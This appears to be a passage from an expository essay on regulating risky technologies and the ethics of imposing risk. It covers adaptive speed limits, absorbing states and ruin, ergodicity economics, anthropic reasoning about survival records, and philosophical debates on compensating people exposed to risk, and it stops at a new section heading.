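People presumably learn about most technologies both by waiting and by using them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model where a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The technology is either good for society, so that more of it is better, or bad, so that more is worse. Evidence about which it is arrives as the scale increases and as time passes, and the two can interact. For example, a drug's side effect might appear only after many patients have taken it for many years, so neither a long small trial nor a short large one would reveal it.

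Because the firm cannot scale down, restraint has option value, as it did for the dock. A firm that holds back now can stop at a lower level if it later gets bad news.

The firm may know more than the regulator and want different things. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain, so it is more willing to gamble than society is. The regulator can choose any scheme of taxes and prohibitions based on how the technology has grown and what the regulator has learned. It wants the scheme with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to gamble.

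Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. It forbids the firm to go any faster and revises the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can do as it likes.

Their first theorem is that no other scheme has a better worst case than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, no scheme can improve on direct control, and the speed limit never does worse than direct control. The firm is keener to gamble than society, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap to avoid a risk, society should also want it to avoid that risk. The firm's private information can therefore only improve the result.

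The second theorem concerns regulators who cannot commit to a rule in advance. Such a regulator might announce a strict rule, then find a reason to abandon it once the firm has scaled up. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only scheme that both has the best worst case and would never leave the regulator with a reason to replace it, whatever had happened before.

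These guarantees protect the regulator only against uncertainty about the firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo take as given the initial probability that the technology is bad, the damage it would do at each scale and how the regulator will learn. A regulator that is wrong about any of these may set the wrong cap. The proofs also require only two possible states of the world and a firm whose payoff is a convex function of society's, which excludes a firm more risk-averse than society. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

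### Harms that give no warning

A gradual start is useful for learning if trouble appears while people can still limit it. Suppose instead that young fish reach the marsh through many channels, and the fishery fails only when a dock has closed most of them. A one-tenth dock then does no damage, but the authority learns nothing from it. The authority builds the rest because doing so still has the better average payoff, and the pilot is worth 1 + 25, or £26 million. The pilot was worth the same in the case of the crab, because the authority suffers the whole loss in both cases if things go badly. Building everything at once would have earned £9 million more.

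A pilot that shows no harm can also be misleading. If the chance that the marsh is a nursery were 50%, the later years would be worth −£25 million on average, and the authority should not build at all. An authority that built the pilot, saw healthy fish and took this as proof of safety would then build the full dock, with an expected loss of £24 million.

An uneventful trial is evidence of safety only if a harmful project would probably have caused visible trouble by then. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, twenty years without a disaster reduce the chance of one from 20% to 8%, because a disaster could happen however few sectors had adopted the technology. If it could happen only after widespread use, twenty years of limited use without a disaster would leave the chance at 20%. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter's call for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight,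 because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. That experience is good evidence about harms that would have appeared at the scales reached so far, but much weaker evidence about harms that would appear only at larger scales.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, there is no reason to scale up gradually if neither use nor time brings information. The best cap is then a fixed level that depends on the initial probabilities, and approaching it more slowly only postpones the gains. Delay can still help if people learn about the danger in some other way, such as by mapping the channels before anyone builds. It can also give them time to make the technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo explain how to extend their results to that case. An authority that can do neither has to decide from the averages alone, and if it builds and is wrong,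 it will see no sign of trouble until the fishery collapses.

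## Losses that end the chance to try again

If a port's fishery collapses without warning, the port authority still exists, and other ports can find out what went wrong. Some losses leave nobody to recover or to learn from them. An absorbing state is a condition that cannot be left once entered, such as death for a person or extinction for a species. If survivors eventually rebuild after a catastrophe, humanity has not entered an absorbing state, although each person who died has.

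People usually defend risky choices by arguing that gains and losses average out over many trials, as when an insurer pays for one burnt house out of the premiums on thousands of others, or that people who make a mistake can correct it next time. Both defences assume that more trials will follow a loss, but none follow a loss that leads to an absorbing state, meaning a state that cannot be left once entered.

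### How repeated risks add up

A small risk becomes a large one if people run it often enough. Suppose an event has the same chance ε of happening at each of N independent attempts. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give the standard formula for the chance that it happens at least once:

1 − (1 − ε)^N

A disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has about a 9.5% chance of happening within a century, and one with a 1% yearly chance has about a 63% chance. Adding the yearly chances gives 10% in the first case, which is nearly right, but 100% in the second, because the sum also counts the risk in years after the disaster has happened.

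The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard rates add up, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that the event happens. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may impose, with 1% a month as an example. A company that stayed at that cap would impose a risk of about 11% over one year and about 45% over five. Gan also separates danger that builds up with time from danger that comes with each technical advance, so exposures cannot always be counted in years.

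In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for precaution on the grounds that small risks of "ruin", their term for an unrecoverable loss, accumulate when repeated. Someone who accepts a tiny chance of ruin and survives has the same reason to accept it again, and anyone who keeps doing so will eventually be ruined. If the chance is one in ten thousand each time, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,930 exposures. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

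That conclusion assumes that the risk doesn't fall. If a danger has a 1% chance of causing ruin this year and the chance halves every year after that, the total chance of ruin is only about 2%. A risk that people have good reason not to repeat also doesn't accumulate. But people should still judge a habit of taking such risks by its total risk, because each one may look acceptable even when the whole series is not.

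### A bet with a high average

A player can repeatedly take a bet that has a 90% chance of multiplying everything they own by 1.5 and a 10% chance of destroying it all. Each round multiplies the player's holdings by 1.35 on average (0.9 × 1.5), so the bet looks equally attractive no matter how many times the player has already taken it.

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Average holding (start = 1) | Holding of a player who has survived |
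|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 59% | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 20 | 58 |
| 20 | 12% | 404 | 3,325 |

After 20 rounds, the average is about 400 times the starting amount, but the player has an 88% chance of having nothing. The average is high only because a few lucky players would have a fortune.

A thousand players could each receive that average by agreeing to share. If each starts with £1,000 and their luck is independent, about 120 of them will still have money after 20 rounds, and an equal division will give everybody roughly £400,000. But if a single draw decides the result for all of them, a loss leaves nobody with money to share. An extinction risk is a single draw for everyone, whereas ordinary deaths are more like independent draws. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk, attributes the survival of the species to people dying at different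 times.

Players can also avoid ruin by staking only part of their holdings in each round. A 70% stake gives the highest long-run growth rate. The average result after 20 rounds is lower, at about 80 times the starting amount, and a typical run of 18 wins and two losses leaves the player with about 20 times the starting amount.

### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters and others recommend choosing by long-run growth instead of expected value, an approach they call ergodicity economics. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) object that an average over possible outcomes means little to a decision-maker who will experience only one of them, and they propose averaging growth over time instead.

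Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average result is a gain of 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6), so a gambler who keeps playing will almost certainly lose about 5% a round in the long run.

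Many economists think expected utility theory already covers this. In that theory, people weight the utility of each outcome, meaning how much it is worth to them, by its probability. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) shows that in a standard investment problem the growth rule gives the same answer as expected utility for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes the approach as traditional growth optimisation with a new justification. Peters and Adamou extend this equivalence to other utility functions, but think a gambler's circumstances, more than their tastes, should determine which function applies.

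Following the growth rule can also lead to terrible choices. *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives the example of someone with $10,000 and three rounds to play. One option divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves less than a cent. The other multiplies it by 10 in every round, except for a one in 10,000 chance each time of wiping out practically everything. Almost everyone would choose the second option, which is nearly certain to leave $10 million. But the growth rule favors the first, because the example makes the unlikely loss so extreme that the second option has the lower average growth rate.

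If ruin is a true absorbing state, any chance of it makes the average growth rate minus infinity. Under the rule, a one in a billion chance of ruin and an even chance are therefore equally unacceptable. The rule is a good warning against repeatedly staking everything on a favourable average, but it is not really about permanence, because the gambler in the coin toss never reaches zero and could always recover with enough luck.

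### Is ruin infinitely bad?

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. They count ruin as infinite harm because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any chance above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit can outweigh, so they think cost–benefit analysis does not apply to ruin. They limit the argument to harms that can spread through a whole system. They think genetically modified crops threaten such harm, but small amounts of nuclear power do not, because the damage from an accident would be local.

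One reply is that expected utility needs no special rule about ruin, because a complete estimate already includes everything people lose after it, just as it includes option value. Suppose an island community expects another thousand good years. A new technique would make the coming year 50% better but has a 1% chance of ending the community at once. An analyst who considers only the coming year would approve the technique, since it raises the expected value from 1 good year to 1.485 (0.99 × 1.5). Over the whole future, however, the technique lowers the expected total from 1,000 good years to about 990, so an analyst who counts all those years would reject it.

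Complete estimates do not always favour caution. A player who values every pound equally should accept the 1.5-times bet in every round, although ruin is almost certain eventually. Most people would stop at some point, presumably because extra wealth matters less to them as they get richer. Someone who values each pound equally up to ten times the original stake, and places no value on money beyond that, should stop after six wins. That plan still carries a 47% risk of losing everything.

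The harm is also unlikely to be infinite. Ruin deprives people of the future they would otherwise have had, and that future is finite on average if other dangers remain. If those dangers posed a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. Taleb and colleagues themselves argue that anything exposed to ruin will eventually reach it.

If ruin were infinitely bad, a ban on risking it would forbid every option. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude that natural causes almost certainly have less than a one in 14,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. That chance is small but not zero, and asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people even if they do nothing. A planner who treats ruin as infinitely bad would therefore assign infinite expected harm to both action and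 inaction, and could not tell which is worse.

Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by treating some natural risks as practically zero, because life has survived them for billions of years. But this requires a threshold below which a chance of ruin does not count, and such a threshold seems hard to set without weighing probabilities against benefits. A planner could instead choose the option with the smallest total chance of ruin. That rule can rank the options, but it would require people to give up any amount of ordinary welfare for the slightest reduction in that chance.

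Critics also point out that people risk their own ruin whenever they cross a road. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to other people, who may even learn from it, and that every life ends anyway. This does distinguish one death from extinction, but death is as absorbing for the pedestrian as extinction is for humanity. If it is reasonable to cross the road, then a risk cannot be forbidden just because the loss would be absorbing. Their answer depends instead on how many people the loss affects and whether anyone survives it.

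### Learning from error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky relied on the other defence of risk-taking, that people correct their mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and people make later ones safer by finding the faults. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have met the demand for a guarantee.

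Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, which prevents harms before they happen, with resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties once they occur. Societies need both, but if they spend heavily on guarding against every conceivable danger, they have less left for coping with the one that occurs. The cost also drives out small producers and concentrates activity in large organisations, whose uniform response is likely to be wrong everywhere at once. Wildavsky therefore wanted a variety of energy sources. This objection is partly right even where ruin is possible, because a badly chosen precaution can make ruin more likely.

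Resilience works only if someone is left to recover. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that if the slightest error could cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky holds in *Searching for Safety* that resilience is usually better, but agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Taleb and colleagues praise trial and error where mistakes stay local. The two sides disagree less about whether to prevent unrecoverable harm than about which dangers could cause it.

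People can sometimes learn about an absorbing state without entering it, for example from near misses or from smaller accidents with the same cause. As with the port authority's pilot, this works only if the small failure resembles the large one.

### What a clean record is worth

When nobody would survive a disaster to learn from it, the most direct evidence people can have about how likely it is is that it has not happened yet. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without a war that killed everyone, but this record is only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through these 81 years would still have been about 44%. Someone who began by thinking that a 1% yearly risk and no risk at all were equally likely should now give the 1% figure a probability of about 31%.

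A longer record would be better evidence. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 a year at the usual 95% standard, engineers need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure. A thousand machines can provide that in thirty years, but there is only one humanity to observe. This is the main reason a clean record is weak evidence of safety when a disaster would leave no observers. Taleb and colleagues compare trusting such a record to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived.

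Some writers argue that people can infer even less than this from survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warn that the long history of life on Earth can give "a false sense of security", because observers will always find themselves on a planet that has escaped destruction, however often planets are destroyed. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Where life has survived, eruptions will have happened in only about one period in eleven, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors observe.

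Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation starts from the true rate, whereas survivors know only the observed frequency and must infer the rate from it. Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods. That record, including life's survival of the eruption, is about 72 times as likely if the true rate is one in eleven as if it is one in two, because the higher rate would probably have produced many more eruptions. Thomas adds that a Martian who could have watched life on Earth end would draw the same conclusion from the same facts, so it makes no difference that people on Earth could not have seen that outcome.

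Thomas's argument is persuasive, but there is still no agreed method for reasoning from one's own existence. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* finds no anthropic shadow under either of the two best-known rules, while Brewer and colleagues defend a different framework. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the possible bias seriously but find that it usually matters little. They start with the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. In their simplest model of the bias, where the ability to study the past can arise at any time, their upper bounds on the yearly risk rise by less than a factor of two. The rise is small because, if extinction were very frequent, the few species that gained this ability would have gained it early and would see only a short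 past.

These long records cover only natural dangers, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no such assurance about dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare. For a technology invented five years ago, humanity's survival so far cannot rule out a yearly extinction risk of 45% at the 95% confidence level.

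## How compensation can justify imposing a risk

The port authority in the earlier examples added up the dock's earnings and the fishery's losses as if they belonged to one person. But shipping firms would take most of the gains and fishing families would suffer the losses, so even a perfect estimate would not give the families a reason to accept the risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that standard risk analysis lets a large enough advantage to some people justify any disadvantage to others. Hansson's example is a factory whose profits benefit all of Sweden while its neighbours bear all the health risks from its pollution.

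In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses a similar case. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path and gets no benefit from air travel. Debris from an aeroplane hits him in his field, and he loses his left arm. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. Nobody could have known that Jeb would be a victim, but airlines should expect about ten victims. The chance of none is only about one in 22,000.

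If Jeb had a strict right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could drive a car in his town. Hansson points out that giving everyone a veto over risks imposed on them would be no better, because neighbours would block each other's cars and coal fires until nobody could do anything.

Compensation may justify imposing a risk on people who have not consented to it. Banning every activity that endangers others would stop ordinary life, and airlines cannot get the consent of ten million people living under a flight path. But if the airlines guarantee full compensation to anyone they injure, those people will end up no worse off even if debris hits them. They therefore seem to have no complaint, and the passengers can still fly.

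### Nozick on crossing boundaries

Nozick (1974) gives the best-known discussion of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it without consent if they compensate the person. He means full compensation, as already defined, and assumes that victims take reasonable steps to limit their losses. He does not think full compensation makes every crossing acceptable.

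One of Nozick's objections is that requiring only full compensation gives one side all the gains from exchange. Suppose a film company would pay up to £1,000 to use a garden for a day, and the owner would accept £200. If they bargain, they will agree on a price somewhere in between. If the company can use the garden without asking, as long as it pays full compensation, it pays £200 and keeps the whole £800 gain. Nozick sees no reason why the company should get all of it. A court could try to award the price they would have agreed on, but the only reliable way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

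Nozick's other main objection is about fear. A man who hears that somebody broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the victim was lucky. He will feel differently if a stranger warns him that he may get the same injury and the same payment in the next month. An attacker could compensate the eventual victim for this fear, but nobody would compensate the many other people who had also been afraid. Nozick therefore thinks that society may ban acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. He finds the fear puzzling, since the injury and payment together leave the victim no worse off, and suggests that people fear the injury whatever they think of the two combined.

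Nozick does not want to ban every crossing without consent, however, because consent is sometimes impossible or very expensive to obtain. The victim may be impossible to reach or to identify in advance. Compensating the victim afterwards may then be acceptable if people do not fear the act and its benefits are great enough, although Nozick admits he has no precise rule for how great they must be. The flights over Jeb's farm seem to meet these conditions, since a one-in-a-million risk frightens few people.

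Nozick considers three policies for risky acts. Society could forbid the act, allow it if the actor pays those who are harmed (ex post compensation), or allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they are harmed (ex ante compensation). He thinks paying everyone may be the fairest policy, but calculating and delivering so many small payments would, in his view, be enormously expensive. He also notes that people could pool these payments to compensate the victims. In Jeb's case, 50 cents each for ten million people comes to $5 million, enough to give ten victims $500,000 each.

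Forbidding a risk can also leave someone worse off. If society stops a person with epilepsy from driving, even though that person might never have hurt anyone, Nozick thinks those who become safer should make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. He admits that he has not worked out this principle exactly. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that Nozick's principles of risk and compensation are both highly dubious, and cites the economist Murray Rothbard's objection that if fear of a risky activity can justify force, there is almost no limit to what people may forbid. These objections are a serious problem for Nozick's defence of the state, which depends on those principles, but the case for compensating Jeb does not need them.

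### Winners who could pay and winners who do

Economists often use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Suppose the flights over Jeb's region are worth $20 million to passengers, and ten injuries at $500,000 each cost $5 million. The flights pass the test by $15 million even if the victims get nothing, because compensation only moves money from one group to the other.

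Correct estimates accounted for all of option value, but even a correct total of gains and losses leaves out whether Jeb was paid. A planner who counts wellbeing instead of dollars will usually want the airlines to pay him, because $500,000 does more for an injured farmer than a few cents each do for the passengers. But even this planner would accept an uncompensated injury if the benefit to passengers were large enough. Anyone who thinks Jeb would still have a complaint must hold that it matters who bears a loss, not only how large and likely it is. On that view, a risk of harm that no payment can make good needs some other justification.

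Nozick uses both standards when he discusses pollution. He argues that an airport's noise is worth tolerating only if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to cover its costs. If the flights continue for that reason, the beneficiaries should actually pay, for instance by soundproofing nearby houses and compensating the owners for any remaining loss in value.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets out the legal distinction between asking first and paying afterwards. Under a property rule, nobody may take what a person is entitled to without their consent, so that person can name a price or refuse. Under a liability rule, others may take it without consent if they pay damages, which a court usually sets. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even if both sides want it.

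Suppose smoke from a factory reaches a neighbour's house. If a property rule protects the neighbour's right to clean air, she can stop the smoke or sell her permission. If a liability rule protects it, the factory can continue but must pay her damages. The law could instead give the factory the right to pollute. Under a property rule, the neighbour would then have to pay a price the factory accepts to get it to stop, while under a liability rule she could make it stop by paying for its losses.

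Liability rules are most useful when bargaining is difficult. *Rethinking Legal Rights* explains that they allow people who value an entitlement more than its holder does to obtain it without negotiating, much as they would in a market. A liability rule suits Jeb's case because an airline cannot bargain with ten million people, any of whom could hold out for a huge sum. By contrast, an attacker who plans to break a particular person's arm can identify that person and ask for consent. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later writers dispute the claim that property rules are more efficient when bargaining is easy.

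Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, warns that whether to allow a risk and who should bear its costs are separate questions, and criticises Nozick for confusing them. A government could allow the flights and either leave Jeb to bear his loss or compensate him from public insurance. Fried is right that the law can answer one question without the other. But the guarantee of compensation is meant to meet Jeb's objection to the flights, so whether they are justified depends partly on whether he will be paid. It matters much less whether the airline or the state pays him.

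### A right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, tries to explain within a theory of rights why people who impose risks owe anything. He argues that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He denies that rights are absolute, so this right does not amount to a veto. Suppose a woman will die without a drug that belongs to her neighbour, who is away. She may take the drug, but she must compensate the neighbour afterwards. McCarthy explains this duty by saying that she infringed the neighbour's right, though permissibly.

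On this view, people may infringe a right if the benefits sufficiently outweigh the burden on its holder. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. A pleasant drive in the country is enough to justify the tiny risk to people who live by the road, but normally nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

McCarthy rejects the simpler view that people have a right only against high risks. Suppose a one in 100,000 risk of death counts as high and a one in a million risk does not. A man who dumps a chemical in a pond, exposing one neighbour to a one in 100,000 risk, would then infringe the neighbour's right. If he instead poured it into a river and exposed a million people to a one in a million risk each, he would infringe nobody's right, even though he should expect to kill one person.

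One difficulty is that drivers do not seem to owe money to everyone they pass. McCarthy answers that there are two ways to compensate someone for bearing a risk. The person who imposes the risk can pay everyone exposed to it, which he calls the Direct Payment Rule, or pay only those who are harmed, which he calls the Natural Lottery Rule. If payment is certain, a promise to pay for any harm already compensates everyone exposed, because they will be no worse off whatever happens.

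McCarthy prefers the Natural Lottery Rule for most risks because it is much easier to follow. With a one in 10,000 risk, paying everyone exposed would take about 10,000 times as many payments as paying only those harmed. It would also require finding out who bore the risk and how large it was, whereas a guarantee to compensate those harmed works even if nobody knows the odds. This is a considerable advantage when experts disagree about probabilities, as long as the payer can afford the compensation.

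This makes the case for paying Jeb after his accident depend largely on convenience. If airlines could send 50 cents to ten million people at no cost, and everyone agreed about the odds, McCarthy's argument would give them little reason to offer the guarantee instead.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Endörfer's reason for paying the victims rests on contractualism rather than convenience. Contractualism is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that right and wrong depend on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so small benefits to millions of people cannot add up to outweigh a grave burden on one person.

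Contractualists disagree about how to apply this theory to risks. Ex ante contractualists consider people's prospects before anything has happened. On this view, Jeb's burden is a one in a million chance of a severe injury, so his objection is weaker than a passenger's objection to losing air travel altogether. Ex post contractualists give full weight to the injury that somebody will foreseeably suffer, even though nobody yet knows who the victim will be.

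Endörfer treats an injury as foreseeable if it is almost certain to happen to someone. He suggests that this happens when each of *n* people has a risk of about 1/*n*. The chance of at least one injury is then only about 63%, but in Jeb's case each person's risk is ten times 1/*n*, so an injury is almost certain.

Unless victims are compensated, the ex post view would prohibit air travel, which most people find absurd. With full compensation, the victims' burden no longer outweighs what passengers would lose from a ban, so the flights can continue. The ex ante view also supports compensation, because it improves the prospects of everyone under the flight path. The two views differ on which kind of compensation people can demand.

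Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. The airlines could pay that amount to each victim, or they could give everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and pay the victims nothing more. Before the accident, each scheme is worth 50 cents to Jeb on average, so a risk-neutral person would have no reason to prefer either. If the airlines offered a dollar in advance, a risk-neutral person would take it. The ex ante view therefore implies that they could give Jeb a dollar and owe him nothing when he lost his arm. Endörfer thinks this would be callous and calls this the callousness objection. On the ex post view, the victims have a strong reason to reject the flights, and paying 50 cents to each of the millions of people who were never hurt does not address that reason.

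One reply is that people have a general duty to help someone in Jeb's condition. If the duty requires only first aid and a drive to hospital, he remains far worse off than he needs to be. If it requires help worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can allow the flights too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage of prohibiting less.

Another reply is that people dislike risk and would insist on the guarantee. Endörfer answers that they would give it up for a large enough payment in advance, such as $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, compared with about $5 million for the guarantee. He argues that contractualists should ignore the total if each contributor's share is small, but even with 200 million contributors, each would owe $500 for the payments and only 2.5 cents for the guarantee. His argument does not require such a large payment, though. Most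 people would probably give up protection against a one in a million risk for two or three dollars, and the callousness objection would still apply.

The airlines could also combine the schemes, giving everyone 50 cents and each victim $500,000. Endörfer replies that this has an expected value of one dollar per person, so a risk-neutral person would have no reason to reject a dollar upfront without guaranteed compensation for victims.

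A better defence of paying in advance, suggested by Nozick's point about pooling, is that Jeb could spend his 50 cents on insurance. But an insurer would have little reason to sell him a policy at that price, and Jeb would have to arrange his own protection against a danger that other people created. His complaint would be weaker if he could easily have bought the insurance and chose to keep the money. Endörfer thinks refusing him more would be callous even if he had chosen the payment in advance. That claim is harder to accept, and the objection to paying in advance is strongest when nobody gave Jeb a choice.

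Endörfer's own view still prohibits some activities. If compensation would be excessively expensive, those who have to pay for it can reasonably reject the activity. He deals separately with harms that no payment can make good, such as death.

### When full compensation is not enough

Some acts are wrong even if the victim ends up no worse off. Endörfer imagines a rule that allows anyone to load five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aim at another person's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for any injury. People could reject this rule because of what it allows others to do to them, even if the money made up for the wound. McCarthy gives a similar example with a much smaller risk. Many people would allow a Sunday drive that exposes someone to a one in a million risk of death, but not a game of Russian roulette that imposes the same risk for the same pleasure. He suggests the player's intentions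 may explain the difference.

Endörfer quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's warning that people pursuing their own ends can come to treat compensation as "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". An airline that guarantees compensation should still inspect its planes and consider safer routes. People under the flight path can reasonably reject a risk if the airline could provide a similar benefit with less danger.

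The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm distinguishes compensation as moral repair from compensation as moral justification. If an airline skips its inspections and debris from its plane hits Jeb, the airline has wronged him, and compensation is a way to repair the wrong. It may also owe him an apology. If the airline took every reasonable precaution and promised in advance to compensate any victims, the promise helps justify the flight. The payment might be the same in both cases, but an airline cannot justify skipping inspections by planning to pay for the consequences.

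It also matters what the money allows Jeb to do. The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes between compensation that gives people new means to pursue the same ends and compensation that helps them pursue different ends. If $500,000 pays for a prosthetic arm and hired help, Jeb can continue to farm. If he has to give up the farm, the money might buy him a comfortable life in town, and he might eventually be just as content. Nozick's definition would count this as full compensation, but Goodin considers it inferior to replacing the means. Jeb had built his life around the farm, and a risk he never agreed to take would have forced him to find a new purpose.

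## Why compensation fails when the harm is death

If the debris had killed Jeb instead of taking off his arm, no payment could have left him as well off as before, because he would not have been alive to benefit from it. The airline could have compensated his family for their loss, but it could not have compensated him. A guarantee of full compensation therefore cannot help to justify exposing him to a risk of death in the way it did for a risk of injury. Yet hardly anyone wants to close roads, building sites or hospitals, even though they all cause some deaths.

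Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, shows how this problem arises in cost–benefit analysis. He considers a version of the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test in which the winners actually pay the losers. Officials ask everyone who would lose from a project for the smallest sum they would accept as full compensation, and the project passes if the winners would pay more than the total. If the project will immediately kill someone who cannot leave money to anyone, no finite sum would compensate that person, so the project fails however large its benefits. Broome thinks it would be a mistake to reject every such project, since one that spared millions of people great suffering might be right even if it was certain to kill somebody.

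### Paying for the risk instead

The economist E. J. Mishan proposed a solution that other economists adopted. Officials usually know only that a project will slightly raise many people's risk of death, not whom it will kill. Most of those people would accept a small risk for a modest payment, so Mishan counted the total of these payments as the cost of the deaths.

Economists calculate the value of a statistical life by dividing the payment people would accept for a small extra risk of death by the size of that risk. If people would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 risk, the value is $10 million. A group of 100,000 people who accept these terms will receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them will die from that risk. The figure does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

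Broome objects that this method exploits people's ignorance of who will die. In one of his cases, a computer has printed the victims' names and officials have sealed them in a box. If the officials opened the box, the people on the list would refuse any sum and the project would fail the test. While the box stays shut, everyone accepts a small payment for a small risk, and the project passes. In another case, a government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare and fatal disease. It knows who has the disease but has not told them, so it can still compensate them cheaply.

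He also compares a project that will kill one known person with a project that will kill a thousand unidentified people. Suppose the thousand will come from a population of 100 million, each of whom would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Their compensation would total $10 billion, but no finite sum would satisfy the one known victim. Mishan's method therefore ranks the project that kills a thousand people above the project that kills one.

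Mishan's defence was that each person is the best judge of their own interests, even if they misjudge the odds. Broome answers that the problem would remain even if everyone knew the odds exactly. The thousand people who are going to die have an interest in refusing every offer, and they accept only because they don't know they are among the thousand. The government doesn't know who they are either, but it knows that some people will die and that no payment would be enough for them.

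This argument is convincing when somebody withholds information about who will die, or could easily get it. It is less convincing when nobody could find out, as when deaths on a road will depend on split-second decisions years from now. Broome thinks this makes no difference, because particular people will die in either case. But people must make their own decisions under the same ignorance, and it doesn't seem unfair to impose a risk that everyone exposed to it would sensibly choose. Endörfer quotes an example from the philosopher Aaron James, in which people accept that ambulances may break traffic rules, although this increases everyone's risk of being run over, because anyone might need an ambulance one day.

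The ambulance argument does not apply to Jeb, who never flies. Even where it works, it shows only that the risk was worth taking for everyone beforehand. Someone killed by an ambulance is worse off than if ambulances had obeyed traffic rules, and the earlier advantage does not compensate them for dying.

### What follows when a project fails

A project that passes the compensation test is an improvement if the winners pay, because some people gain and nobody loses. Failing the test shows only that no set of payments could protect everyone from loss. A project that harms some people and helps others may still be the right choice, so Broome does not conclude that projects that kill people are wrong. The test therefore cannot settle whether to go ahead with any project that causes a death, which has to be judged in some other way.

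He compares money with roses. If officials tried to compensate people in roses, no number would make up for a serious loss, and many worthwhile projects would appear to have infinite costs. People would conclude that roses were a poor measure of those losses, not that the losses were infinitely bad. Similarly, a life need not have infinite value just because no sum of money compensates for a death.

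In *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, Linnerooth (1982) accepts the conclusion but finds a flaw in the comparison between money and roses. Roses are worth as much in the rain as in the sunshine, so someone who receives them for enduring a wet day can still enjoy or exchange them, but money is worth less to people the less likely they are to live to spend it. Money therefore compensates people less well as the risk of death rises, and it may stop working long before death is certain.

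### How large a risk can money cover?

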